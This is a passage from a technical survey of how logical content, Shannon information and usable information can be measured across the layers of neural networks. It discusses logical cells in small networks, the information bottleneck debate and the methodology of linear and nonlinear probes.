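| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle, two hidden layers | second | 20 | 15 | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| Circle, three hidden layers | second | 26 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle, three hidden layers | third | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Line, two hidden layers | second | 21 | 22 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Line, three hidden layers | second | 17 | 22 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
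| Line, three hidden layers | third | 15 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row adds up to 26 in a layer of 25 cells, so the counts contain at least one mistake.

No cell in the third hidden layer represents partial overlap, but partial overlap follows when a "disjoint" cell and an "inclusion" cell both indicate no. Belfiore and colleagues link this absence to the longer logical formula for partial overlap. A simpler explanation is geometric. The green bar lies inside the red one when their centres are less than about 1 unit apart, and the bars are disjoint beyond about 4 units. As the distance grows, a cell for either of these cases has to switch only once, while a cell for partial overlap would have to switch on at about 1 unit and off again at about 4.

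Frequency does not explain it. If the bars were placed at random on the circle, they would be disjoint in about 56% of pictures, overlap partly in 33% and form an inclusion in only 11%.

The network generalised moderately well to new pictures. Its error rate was 12% when the bars grew to 6 and 4 units, 12% when they swapped colours, and 8% when both changes were combined. After a colour swap, cells that had responded to "red but not green" responded to "green but not red". These cells had been distinguishing the long bar from the short one, and the long bar was always red in training.

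Belfiore and colleagues then trained a network on bars of either colour with lengths of 2, 4, 6 or 8 units, in a space of 23. It also had to report which bar was inside the other. It made about 1% errors, even on bars of 3, 5 and 7 units that it had not seen in training. Two of the 25 cells in its third hidden layer are enough to solve the whole task:

| | Cell 25 positive: disjoint, or green inside red | Cell 25 negative: partial overlap, or red inside green |
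| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cell 1 positive: partial overlap, or green inside red** | green inside red | partial overlap |
| **Cell 1 negative: disjoint, or red inside green** | disjoint | red inside green |

A single cell couldn't do this, because its two values can't separate four answers. Of the other 23 cells, 9 were for "disjoint", 5 for inclusion of either kind, 6 for green inside red and 3 for red inside green.

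Every proposition in this layer is a single answer or a combination of answers. No cell indicated simply that the red bar was longer, although that would have helped distinguish the two kinds of inclusion. There was no sign in these experiments of wider knowledge about the bars.

### Whether logic grows while accuracy stays level

The paper's introduction states that in both experiments the error reaches about 1 in 100 with one hidden layer and stays there with two or three, while the logic keeps developing. If so, logical content would measure something that accuracy does not.

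The detailed results are less clear-cut. In the bar experiment, Belfiore and colleagues report "a dramatic improvement" in both the training loss and the number of errors when they added a second hidden layer, and the error settled at about 1 in 100 only then. The eye and hand network also learned "much better and easier" with a second hidden layer. Logic and performance therefore improved together from one hidden layer to two. The claim holds better for the step from two hidden layers to three in the bar experiment, where the error stayed about the same while saturated cells replaced the waves.

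Networks that classified well without developing the logic are better evidence that accuracy and logic can occur separately. One is the network with the asymmetric output, and another was trained on the bars. Belfiore and colleagues at first included pictures in which the two bars coincided exactly, but the network failed to recognise these rare cases. When they made such pictures as common as the others, accuracy was good but most of the logical behaviour disappeared, so they left coinciding bars out of the main experiment.

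Most of these comparisons are between separately trained networks, but a measure of layers should also show growth across the layers of one network. The three-layer network for bars on a line provides some evidence of this, since 39 of the 50 cells in its second hidden layer stood for "disjoint" or "inclusion", and all the cells in the third did. Belfiore and colleagues left the variability of such counts to later work.

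### What the observer contributes

Belfiore and colleagues concede that their measure is not purely objective. It depends on the data, on the network and its training, and on which propositions they choose to test. In principle they could remove their choice by testing every proposition, but there are far too many. They compare this to physics, where the result of an experiment depends on what someone decides to measure.

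The choice of propositions also has to be restrictive. Belfiore and colleagues note that if propositions could refer to particular ranges of direction, the information in the eye and hand experiment would always be at its maximum, even at the input. D'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) make the general point in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* that without a principled way of linking logic to activity, every network represents all possible logical knowledge. Restricting the propositions to the possible answers avoids this, but then the measure can find only what the researcher already had in mind.

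At first, Belfiore and colleagues classified cells by looking at plots. Later they used an automatic rule. It divides the range of activity at −1/3 and 1/3, and counts a cell as logical for a condition if more than 80% of its activities fall in one of the three intervals. The rule makes the method repeatable but weakens its proofs, because the implications may now have exceptions. For most cells, around 95% of activities fell in one interval, so combining several implications raises the same problem as relaxing Dretske's requirement of certainty.

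Belfiore and colleagues acknowledge that an observer may be able to deduce the answer from a layer even if the network does not use that layer's logic. They therefore compared the logic with the weights in a further experiment with a third, blue bar and six possible answers. For every group of three cells in the last hidden layer, they recorded in a matrix A which answers each sign excludes, then computed WA, where W is the matrix of weights from those cells to the output. If the weights carry out the deduction, WA should be close to the identity matrix, so that each condition activates only its own output. About 5% of the groups could decide all six answers. Groups that could decide more answers tended to have larger weights and a WA closer to the identity. This is a correlation, and Belfiore and colleagues do not report any interventions on the cells.

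All these networks are tiny, with at most 55 cells in any hidden layer. In harder tasks, such as fully describing how three bars overlap, the cells were less clearly saturated and behaved more like probability estimators. The paper states that logical cells persist in larger networks, but its evidence is an internal technical report at Huawei, where the work was done.

### The topos account

*Topos and Stacks of Deep Neural Networks*, a companion work by Belfiore and Bennequin (2021), places these ideas in a general mathematical theory. A topos is a collection of mathematical objects and functions that has its own internal logic. Belfiore and Bennequin build one from a network by assigning each layer its set of possible activities and each connection the function that turns one layer's activity into the next layer's.

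When the layers form a simple chain, a truth value in this logic specifies the first layer at which a proposition holds, if there is one. A chain of three layers has four truth values, since a proposition can first hold at the first, second or third layer, or not hold at all. A proposition that holds at one layer also holds at all later ones. Propositions therefore become more settled towards the output by construction, so the theory is not independent evidence that they do so in real networks.

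The "stacks" in the title add a language and a set of symmetries to each layer. For example, a cat is still a cat when it is moved to another part of a picture. Under certain conditions, theories can pass forwards through the network and propositions backwards. Belfiore and Bennequin define quantities of semantic information by analogy with Shannon's entropy, and these generalise Carnap and Bar-Hillel's content. They distinguish information accessible in theory, which covers everything a layer's language can express, from information that a trained network's activity makes accessible in practice. The experiments with cells concern only information accessible in practice.

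*Category-Theoretical and Topos-Theoretical Frameworks in Machine Learning* (Jia, Peng and colleagues, 2024) says that the practical usefulness of much of the research in this area is still debated. Later work has extended the mathematics to transformers. *The Topos of Transformer Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2024) argues that transformers correspond to a richer kind of logic than several older designs do, but it analyzes what transformers can express and does not measure the content of trained layers.

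### Larger networks

The closest tests on larger networks come from software verification. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) looks for patterns of active and inactive neurons in one layer that guarantee a certain output. A solver checks mathematically that every possible input that produces the pattern leads to that output, whereas Belfiore and colleagues derive their implications from observed inputs.

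One of their networks advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions and has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. They found a pattern at the fifth hidden layer that covered 109,417 of 384,221 inputs and was associated with the advice "clear of conflict". After tightening the pattern twice, they proved that it guaranteed this advice. They warn that the choice of layer matters because a pattern close to the output may contain little information beyond the output itself.

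That warning applies to an example in *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025), which presents a software tool based on this method. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the tool took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5, but the rule concerned the last layer, which has one neuron for each digit. For a rule about the digit 2 at the preceding layer, the solver ruled out only six of the other nine digits before it ran out of time.

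Gopinath and colleagues also tried the tool on CLIP, a much larger model that matches pictures with captions. They looked for rules at its 18th layer that would predict whether it had classified a picture of a car or truck correctly. The example rules they report were right every time on the training pictures, but on new pictures the rule for correct classifications was right 67% of the time and the rule for incorrect ones 36%. The layer has 263,168 activations and they used only 497 pictures, so it would be easy to find rules that fit the training pictures by chance. A rule that holds for every observed input is therefore weak evidence in a large layer unless researchers also test it on new inputs.

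A graded measure does not require strict implications. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations based on Partial Information Decomposition* (Ehrlich et al., 2022) estimates how many neurons one must read together to obtain a typical piece of information about the correct label. In networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, this number fell from one hidden layer to the next. Similarly, as the eye and hand networks gained layers, one could deduce the condition from fewer cells.

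A low number can mean that one neuron holds the information alone or that many neurons hold copies of it. *Shannon observables* (2025) separates these cases by measuring how much information is lost when a neuron is removed. In its digit-reading networks, among layers of equal size, the deeper ones had more copies and depended less on any one neuron. The last hidden layer for the coloured bars also had many copies, with 15 neurons that all indicated whether the bars were disjoint.

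## Shannon information between a layer, its input and the answer

Researchers can also calculate mutual information for a whole layer at once, without choosing propositions or looking for saturated cells. They treat the layer as a single random variable T. With X for the input and Y for the correct answer, each layer gets two scores:

- I(X;T), the number of bits the layer has about the input
- I(T;Y), the number of bits it has about the answer.

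In a network without randomness, the input X determines the layer's activations T, so H(T|X) = 0. The layer's information about the input, I(X;T), therefore equals the entropy of its activations, H(T).

### Information about the answer never grows with depth

The data-processing inequality is a theorem that computing on data cannot raise its mutual information with anything else. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so for layers T₁, T₂ and so on up to the network's output Ŷ,

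I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(Ŷ;Y)

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X;Ŷ).

*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) points out that later layers cannot recover information about the answer once a layer has lost it. Suppose that layer 7 allowed better predictions of the answer than layer 6. Anyone with layer 6's activations could carry out layer 7's computation and make the same predictions, so layer 6 must already have contained the information.

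By the data processing inequality, the input always has at least as much Shannon information about the answer as any layer, so a search for the first layer with the most information ends at layer 0, the input itself. Shannon's measure therefore cannot show meaning appearing at some depth. Usable information can increase with depth because it counts only the information that a reader with limited computation can extract.

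The inequality applies to a whole layer. A single token's vector in a transformer can still gain information from the other tokens' vectors, as the last token's vector did between layers 0 and 1 in Venkatesh's experiment.

In the two-bit network, the scores in bits are:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About the input, I(X;T) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| About the answer, I(T;Y) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

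The hidden layer merges two of the four inputs, but each of its states still determines the answer, so it keeps the full 1 bit of information about the answer. The alternative network, which adds "a and not b" to "b and not a", gets the same scores even though its hidden layer merges a different pair of inputs, because the scores measure only how much information a layer has, not which inputs it distinguishes.

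Both scores also stay the same under any reversible relabelling of the layer's states, even one that makes the information much harder to extract.

### The information bottleneck

Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that a good layer keeps the information that predicts the answer and discards the rest. They expressed this as a trade-off called the information bottleneck, in which the best representation minimises

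I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The number β sets the weight of a bit about the answer relative to a bit about the input. The layers of the two-bit network score 2 − β, 1.5 − β and 1 − β, and lower is better, so the output always has the best score of the three. When β is below 1, a layer that discarded everything would do better still, with a score of 0. No layer can have more bits about the answer than about the input, and the output reaches this limit with 1 bit of each.

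They argued for discarding information because training data are limited. A layer with I(X;T) bits about the input has roughly 2^I(X;T) distinguishable states, and the network has to learn from examples what each state implies about the answer. In the bound they used, the possible error grows in proportion to the number of states but shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. They concluded that a network must compress its input to generalise (perform well on new inputs).

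Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tested the idea in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* by plotting each layer as a point on the information plane, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical. Each layer's point moves along a path during training.

Their network sorted inputs of 12 binary digits, 4,096 possible inputs in all, into two classes. Its layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons and used the activation function tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. To calculate the information, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each neuron's activity fell into. They averaged the paths of 50 networks with different random starting weights.

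The paths had two phases. For the first few hundred epochs, or passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the answer. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this to the network fitting its training labels. Over the thousands of epochs that followed, the layers lost information about the input, which the researchers called compression. The early gain is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the inequality compares layers at one moment in training and the gain happened over time.

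They also proposed a cause for the compression. Training adjusts the weights using small random batches of examples, and at around epoch 350 the differences between batches became larger than the average adjustment. They argued that the weights then wandered at random, that this caused compression, and that compression was largely responsible for the lack of overfitting in deep learning. But when they trained on only 5% of the inputs, the compression phase also removed information about the answer.

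### Compression and the choice of activation function

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the two phases with tanh. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a widely used function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. With 100 bins, information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, so there was no compression phase.

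A single neuron shows why. Suppose its input is a random number that follows a bell curve, and training gradually increases its weight. While the weight is small, tanh is nearly a straight line, so a larger weight spreads the activity over more bins and the measured information rises. When the weight is very large, nearly every input pushes tanh close to −1 or 1, so almost all the activity falls into the two end bins and the information drops to about 1 bit, the same as a coin flip. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for half of its inputs, but its outputs for the other half keep spreading out as the weight grows, so its information keeps rising.

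Saxe and colleagues also challenged the explanation. Tanh networks compressed just as much when each adjustment used the entire training set, which removes the randomness between batches. Some networks generalised well without compressing, and tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed while overfitting.

In one experiment that bears directly on meaning, they gave a network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that were noise. The network's total information about the input did not fall. Its information about the noise inputs rose at first and then fell, while its information about the relevant ones increased. The horizontal axis of the information plane plots only the total, so it did not show that the network had become more selective.

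Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on the review site OpenReview that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information, and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. According to *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021), Saxe and colleagues then tried two other estimators and still found no compression with ReLU.

### What the bins were measuring

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) showed that the true value of I(X;T), the information a layer's activations T carry about the input X, could not have changed in the original tanh experiment. Tanh is strictly monotone, so different weighted sums always give a neuron different activations. Two of the 4,096 input patterns could produce identical activations only if their weighted sums matched exactly, and for almost all weights this never happens.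 The activations at every layer therefore identify the input completely, so H(X|T) = 0 and I(X;T) = H(X) = 12 bits at every layer and every epoch. Even a layer of two neurons can preserve all 12 bits in the later decimal places of its activations.

If the inputs vary continuously, as idealised images do, the result is infinite, because an exact real number has endless digits and each can carry more information.

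In the two-bit network, both hidden units give the bits equal weights, so (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same sum. With weights of 1 and 1.01, the four inputs would produce sums of 0, 1, 1.01 and 2.01. Units with a sharp threshold would still merge the middle two inputs, but tanh units would keep them slightly apart, and the hidden layer would have 2 bits instead of 1.5. Coarse enough bins would merge them again and bring the estimate back to 1.5 bits.

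The same argument applies to I(T;Y), the information a layer has about the answer. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, notes that when each input in a dataset produces different activations, every layer has as much information about the answer as the input does. This also holds for an untrained network with random weights, so the true value of I(T;Y) cannot distinguish a network that has learned the task from an untrained one.

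The binned estimates did change during training, and Goldfeld and colleagues found that they tracked how spread out the activations were. A binned estimate is high when activations are spread over many bins and low when they are concentrated in a few. Geiger illustrates this with 512 inputs in four equal classes. The estimate is 9 bits if every input falls into its own bin, 2 bits if each class has its own bin, and 0 if all inputs fall into one bin. A fall from 9 to 2 bits would mean that the activations for inputs of the same class had moved close together.

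### Networks with real noise

Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to the output of every hidden neuron, during both training and use, so that the quantity they used to study compression could change. Noise makes nearby activations impossible to tell apart, so the network loses information. A little noise barely affected performance. Networks that read handwritten digits made about 50 errors on average without noise, 51 with a noise level of 0.1 and 86 with 0.2.

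They explain compression using a single noisy tanh neuron and four inputs, with −3, −1 and 1 in one class and 3 in the other. The weight starts at zero, so all four outputs coincide and the neuron has no information about its input. As the weight grows, the outputs separate, and they would provide 2 bits if fully distinguishable. The outputs for −3, −1 and 1 then merge again near the lower limit of tanh, so the neuron distinguishes only between the two classes, which leaves about 0.81 bits.

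The number of samples needed to measure this in a whole layer grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Even for the original network, which had at most 12 neurons in a layer, their theorem required 4 billion samples to keep the error within 10% of the plotted range. They used 4 million, after checking that more samples did not change the results.

In the noisy version of that network, information about the input rose as the activations spread out and fell as they clustered. Constraining the weights to stop neurons from saturating removed both the tight clusters and the compression, and accuracy on new inputs was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. This is strong evidence that clustering causes compression and that good performance requires neither.

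They also examined an ordinary digit-reading network without noise. Its layers were so wide that, even with only two bins per neuron, nearly every one of 10,000 images had its own pattern at every layer, so the information plane would have shown nothing. Distances between images were more revealing. After only one epoch, the last two of the four layers separated same-class pairs from different-class pairs, while the first two barely separated them. This clustering is closer to meaning than a count of bits is, and neighbourhood measures can track it directly.

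### The case for compression since then

Geiger's review covers 20 sets of experiments. Six found compression, five did not and nine had mixed results. One of the five was by Schwartz-Ziv and a co-author. Geiger warns that information planes made with different estimators show different things even though their axes have the same labels. Some estimates break the data-processing inequality. In one network, a layer of 2 neurons fed a layer of 12, and the later layer had the higher estimate throughout training because more neurons allow more combinations of bins.

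Some later results suggest that compression is not limited to tanh networks. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, adjusted the bins to each layer's activity. ReLU networks compressed in some runs but not on average over 50 runs. Networks with several other activation functions that do not level off at both ends did compress on average, so saturation cannot be the whole explanation. Darlow and Storkey (2020), in *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?*, found compression in image classifiers with activation functions from the ReLU family. They replaced bins with models that reconstruct the image from a layer's activity, so their estimate depends on how much information those models can extract.

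Lorenzen and colleagues removed the estimation error by training networks whose neurons could take only 256 values, so the information was finite and they could calculate it exactly. On the original 12-digit task, the output layer compressed in every experiment. The last hidden layer also compressed with tanh, but no hidden layer did with ReLU. For handwritten digits, they found a small amount of compression in a network that narrowed to two neurons and reached about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, but their hidden layers stayed at the maximum information throughout. Some small networks therefore do compress, but compression in the hidden layers was not necessary for higher accuracy.

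In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) studied 375 networks whose measured neurons were either on or off. They found that with 10,000 test images, the estimates are reliable only for layers with at most about ten such neurons. In wider layers, nearly every image produces a different pattern, so the estimate approaches log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, whatever the network has learned.

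Within these limits, the value fell at least 25% from its highest point in most experiments. In one digit-reading network, a layer's value ended slightly above log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which suggests that the layer had nearly reduced the images to ten patterns, one per digit. This is the clearest case of a layer keeping the answer and little else. Across tasks and designs, networks with more compressed layers did not consistently perform better on new inputs.

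For large networks, evidence of compression still depends on estimates. *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) reports that the entropy of layers in the image classifier VGG16 rises and then falls during training. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious recent case for compression in language models. They compare the direction of each token's vector with a set of random reference directions, give more weight to the closer ones, and calculate the entropy of the average weights. This softened version of binning works for very wide layers.

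During the training of OLMo2 7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, information about both the input and the following text first increased. Information about the input then fell, and the model slowly approached the limit where all its information about the input is also information about the following text. Smaller models had difficulty compressing the input late in training. Across six model families, models closer to this limit tended to score better on six benchmarks.

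These results show that the estimate is useful, but not that the layers have lost Shannon information. Like the binned estimates, it measures how vectors are arranged. Most long stretches of text occur only once, so Conklin and colleagues mostly used a single input token and a single following token as labels. Compression therefore means that a vector's direction depends less on the identity of the input token, a surface property. They also averaged the scores over all layers, so the main results do not show at which depth the change occurs.

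*What do your logits know?* (2026) gives a reason to expect little loss of information in language models. Transformers have residual connections, which tend to inhibit compression because they add each layer's result to the previous vector instead of replacing it. Even late layers contain very rich information.

### How much of the input a layer discards

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks*, ask a more limited question: how much can one picture change before a layer's activations change noticeably? They add random noise to every pixel and look for the largest amounts that keep the activations within a set distance of the originals. If σᵢ is the standard deviation of the noise in pixel i, the layer's score is

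H = Σᵢ (log σᵢ + ½ log 2πe).

This score is called strict information discarding, and a high score means the layer discards a lot of detail. The permitted change is set at 1.5 times the change that a small, standard amount of noise causes in the same layer, so that layers can be compared.

A second score, reconstruction uncertainty, measures how well a trained decoder can restore the picture from the layer. The two scores can differ. A layer might not use a pixel in a clear blue sky, but the decoder could fill it in from neighbouring pixels. A layer that computed only the sum of all the pixels would use every pixel, but a decoder could not restore any of them from that sum.

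Ma and colleagues applied these scores to nine networks. Deeper networks usually discarded more than shallow ones. Networks that they had deliberately damaged by inserting a poorly designed block of layers also discarded more, and the block sharply increased the loss. Networks trained to classify pictures and networks trained to reproduce them had similar strict discarding scores, although the two tasks require different information.

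The amount of information a layer discards therefore does not reliably indicate how much meaning it keeps. In the two-bit network, the output discards one of the input's two bits of information and keeps the answer. A layer that copied only a would also discard one bit, but it would contain no information about whether the bits differ, since the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for either value of a. The input layer also contains the whole answer, although it discards nothing.

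To check whether a layer discards more of the background than of the object, Ma and colleagues mark the object in each picture and subtract the average information discarded inside it from the average discarded outside. In networks trained to recognise bird species, the high layers of the VGG networks drew more on the bird than those of the older AlexNet, but their low layers drew more on the background. A high value of this measure shows that a layer draws mainly on the bird's pixels, but not that it distinguishes between species.

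## Usable information: what a limited reader can extract from a layer

Shannon information measures what a reader with unlimited computation could extract, so the Shannon information about the answer can't grow with depth. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) instead limit the reader to a stated set of predictors and measure how much a representation helps the best of them. They call this V-information, or usable information. It can rise from one layer to the next, so it can show that a property has become easier to read.

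### Limiting the reader

Suppose a reader wants to predict a property Y, such as whether a picture shows a lion, from a layer's representation X. The predictive family V is the set of predictors that the reader may use. Each predictor f turns a representation x into probabilities for the possible values of Y, and f[x](y) is the probability it gives to the value y. Each predictor must also give probabilities when it receives no representation, which is written ∅.

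A prediction costs −log₂ f[x](y) bits, where y is the true value. The cost is 0 if the predictor was certain and right, and 1 bit if it gave the true value a probability of 1/2. The V-entropy is the lowest average cost that the family can reach or approach:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[∅](y)

Usable information is the amount by which the representation lowers this cost:

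I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

Xu and colleagues add one condition, which they call optional ignorance. The reader must be able to ignore the representation and give the same probabilities for every input. This guarantees that usable information is never negative.

They use an encrypted message to show how computation can create usable information. Anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt the message, so the encrypted text and the plain text contain the same Shannon information about an opponent's plans. A reader limited to ordinary language processing learns almost nothing from the encrypted text but a good deal from the plain text. Decryption therefore adds usable information without adding Shannon information.

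Usable information can rise between two layers only when the reader cannot perform the computation between them itself. A linear reader can absorb any linear step into its own weights, so only a nonlinear step can give it more usable information.

The arrow in I_V(X → Y) matters because predicting Y from X can be easy even when predicting X from Y is hard. For example, encrypting a message with a public key is easy, but recovering the message without the private key is extremely hard. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it doesn't capture this difference.

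### The two-bit network with a linear reader

Suppose the reader of the two-bit network is a logistic predictor. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant c, and converts the total s into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that the bits differ.

At layer 0 this reader can do no better than guess. The totals for (0, 1) and (1, 0), where the bits differ, add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the totals for (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the bits are equal. Any weights that raise the average total for one pair therefore raise it equally for the other. The best setting is w₁ = w₂ = c = 0, which gives each answer a probability of 1/2 and a loss of 1 bit. Guessing without the representation also gives a loss of 1 bit, so the usable information is 0.

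At layer 1 the reader can compute 10 × (OR − AND − 0.5), which is 5 when the bits differ and −5 when they don't. It then assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.993, for a log loss of about 0.01 bits. Larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is 1 bit.

| Information in bits | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shannon, whether the bits differ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
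| Usable by a logistic reader, whether the bits differ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Usable by a logistic reader, the value of a | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Depth can also reduce usable information. The reader can copy a from layer 0. At layer 1, it can be sure of a only when the hidden state is (0, 0) or (1, 1), which happens half the time. It can learn nothing about a from the output.

These results depend on the reader. If it could also multiply its two inputs together, it could compute a + b − 2ab, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 otherwise. It could then extract the full bit at layer 0, and the hidden layer would add no usable information.

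### What an ordinary probe estimates

Training a probe means searching a predictive family for the predictor with the lowest average loss. The trained probe's average loss on new examples estimates H_V(Y|X), and subtracting it from the entropy of the labels gives an estimate of usable information. If pictures with and without lions are equally common, the label entropy is 1 bit, so an average loss of 0.3 bits gives an estimate of 0.7 bits. The estimate tends to be too low because training may not find the best predictor in the family.

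Usable information has two familiar measures as special cases. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V consists of linear predictors of a number, each placing a bell curve of fixed width around its prediction, usable information equals R² multiplied by the variance of that number. True usable information can't be negative, so a negative R², such as the −0.17 that Venkatesh found at layer 0, comes from estimating R² on new prompts with a small sample.

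Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on the error when the estimate comes from fitting the family to N examples. With a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate differs from the true value by at most

4R_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

Here B is the largest magnitude that the logarithm of a predicted probability can have, and R_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit random noise on N examples. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as many examples halve the limit. For a very flexible family, R_N can be so large that the limit is of little use. Even so, usable information is much easier to estimate than Shannon information, for which Goldfeld and colleagues found that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer.

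### Linear probes in image networks

Alain and Bengio's readers were linear probes, which multiply a layer's activations h by a matrix W, add a vector b, and convert the results into class probabilities. Training such a probe can't get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the best solution, so a poor score is unlikely to be caused by a failure in training.

They first tried the probes on a small network for handwritten digits, placing one on each side of every operation. Before training, when the weights were random, the probes' error already fell from 8% to 2% along the network, with the biggest drop at the first ReLU, a nonlinear step. After training, the error fell at every step apart from one small rise. A property can therefore become easier to read even in a network that has learned nothing, so a rise in a probe's score needs to be compared with the rise in an untrained network.

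In ResNet-50, the probes' error also fell with depth, but the deeper probes received more numbers as input. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel of a layer over the whole image. This left one number per channel, or 3 at the input, 256 after the first block and 2,048 after the last. Some of the improvement with depth may come from this pooling, which removes most of the spatial detail from the early layers.

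Training optimizes for easily separable classes only at the last layer. The earlier layers also steadily distill the input into a more useful form, which Alain and Bengio therefore regard as a by-product.

### How strong the reader should be

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the strongest probe they can train. They take the aim of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information between a property T and a representation R. Any probe q gives a lower bound:

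I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R),

where H_q is the probe's average cost. The gap is the average divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, so a better probe gives a closer estimate. On this view it makes no sense to ask whether the layer encodes the property or the probe has learned the task, because the two are the same thing.

They then draw the awkward conclusion that a perfect probe would measure a fact about the language and reveal nothing about BERT, a widely used language model. BERT almost certainly produces different vectors for different sentences, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do.

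The experiments covered eleven languages, and each estimate used the best of 50 trained probes. They compared BERT's vectors with those of fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. BERT gave more information than fastText about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in only five languages, and the largest gain was 0.27 bits, in Korean. It gave more information about the grammatical relation between two words in all eleven, and the largest gain was 0.55 bits out of 4.48, in English.

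In the other six languages, the estimated gain for parts of speech was slightly negative. The true gain can't be negative, because the word's identity can be recovered from BERT's vector, so even these probes fell well short of Shannon's ideal reader. They measured the information that a certain kind of network could use with a certain amount of training data.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may make grammar easier to extract. They recommend that future work define ease of extraction properly, and name Xu and colleagues' theory as a possible attempt. Ease of extraction is what matters for finding the depth at which a property becomes available, because a reader without limits could always do at least as well with the input. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, also defend the distinction between a layer that is rich in knowledge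 and a probe that has learned the task.

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) use a symmetry to choose the family of readers. They prove that, under mild conditions, if two models always produce the same output scores, their final representations differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. Such a change of coordinates shouldn't make a readable property unreadable. If the family must also be a finite-dimensional linear space, it can only consist of polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes have degree 1, and the reader that could multiply a by b has degree 2.

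The theorem doesn't determine which degree to use, and the symmetry holds for the final layer, while most probing concerns earlier ones. The theorem also depends heavily on the requirement of a linear space. Small neural networks of a fixed width meet the symmetry condition too, and are excluded only because adding two of them together generally requires a wider network. The choice of degree can matter a great deal. In Pythia language models of several sizes, a simple degree-2 probe beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20 AUROC points on a task that required comparing two tokens. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

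Other recent comparisons found much smaller differences. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) tested 19 layers in four speech-processing models, and a small neural network's accuracy minus a linear probe's ranged from −4.1 to +0.4 points. The negative values again reflect imperfect training, since a stronger family should do at least as well. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), nonlinear probes were more accurate than linear ones, but in Qwen2.5-VL-7B the accuracy of both rose up to layer 20 and then declined.

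*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that at layers where a linear probe could read the property well, a nonlinear probe scored at most 0.75 points higher. At layer 0 of one network that tracked nested brackets, however, the nonlinear probe scored about 6 points higher. Some of the information there was in a nonlinear form that later layers made linear, so someone using only a linear probe would conclude that it first appears at a later layer than it does.

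### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe can score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by training the same kind of probe on labels that have no linguistic meaning. For part-of-speech tagging, they give each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn in proportion to how often each tag really occurs. The word keeps that tag everywhere, so "run" might always be an adjective. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying the word and memorising its tag, so it can beat chance only on words that occurred in its training data. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

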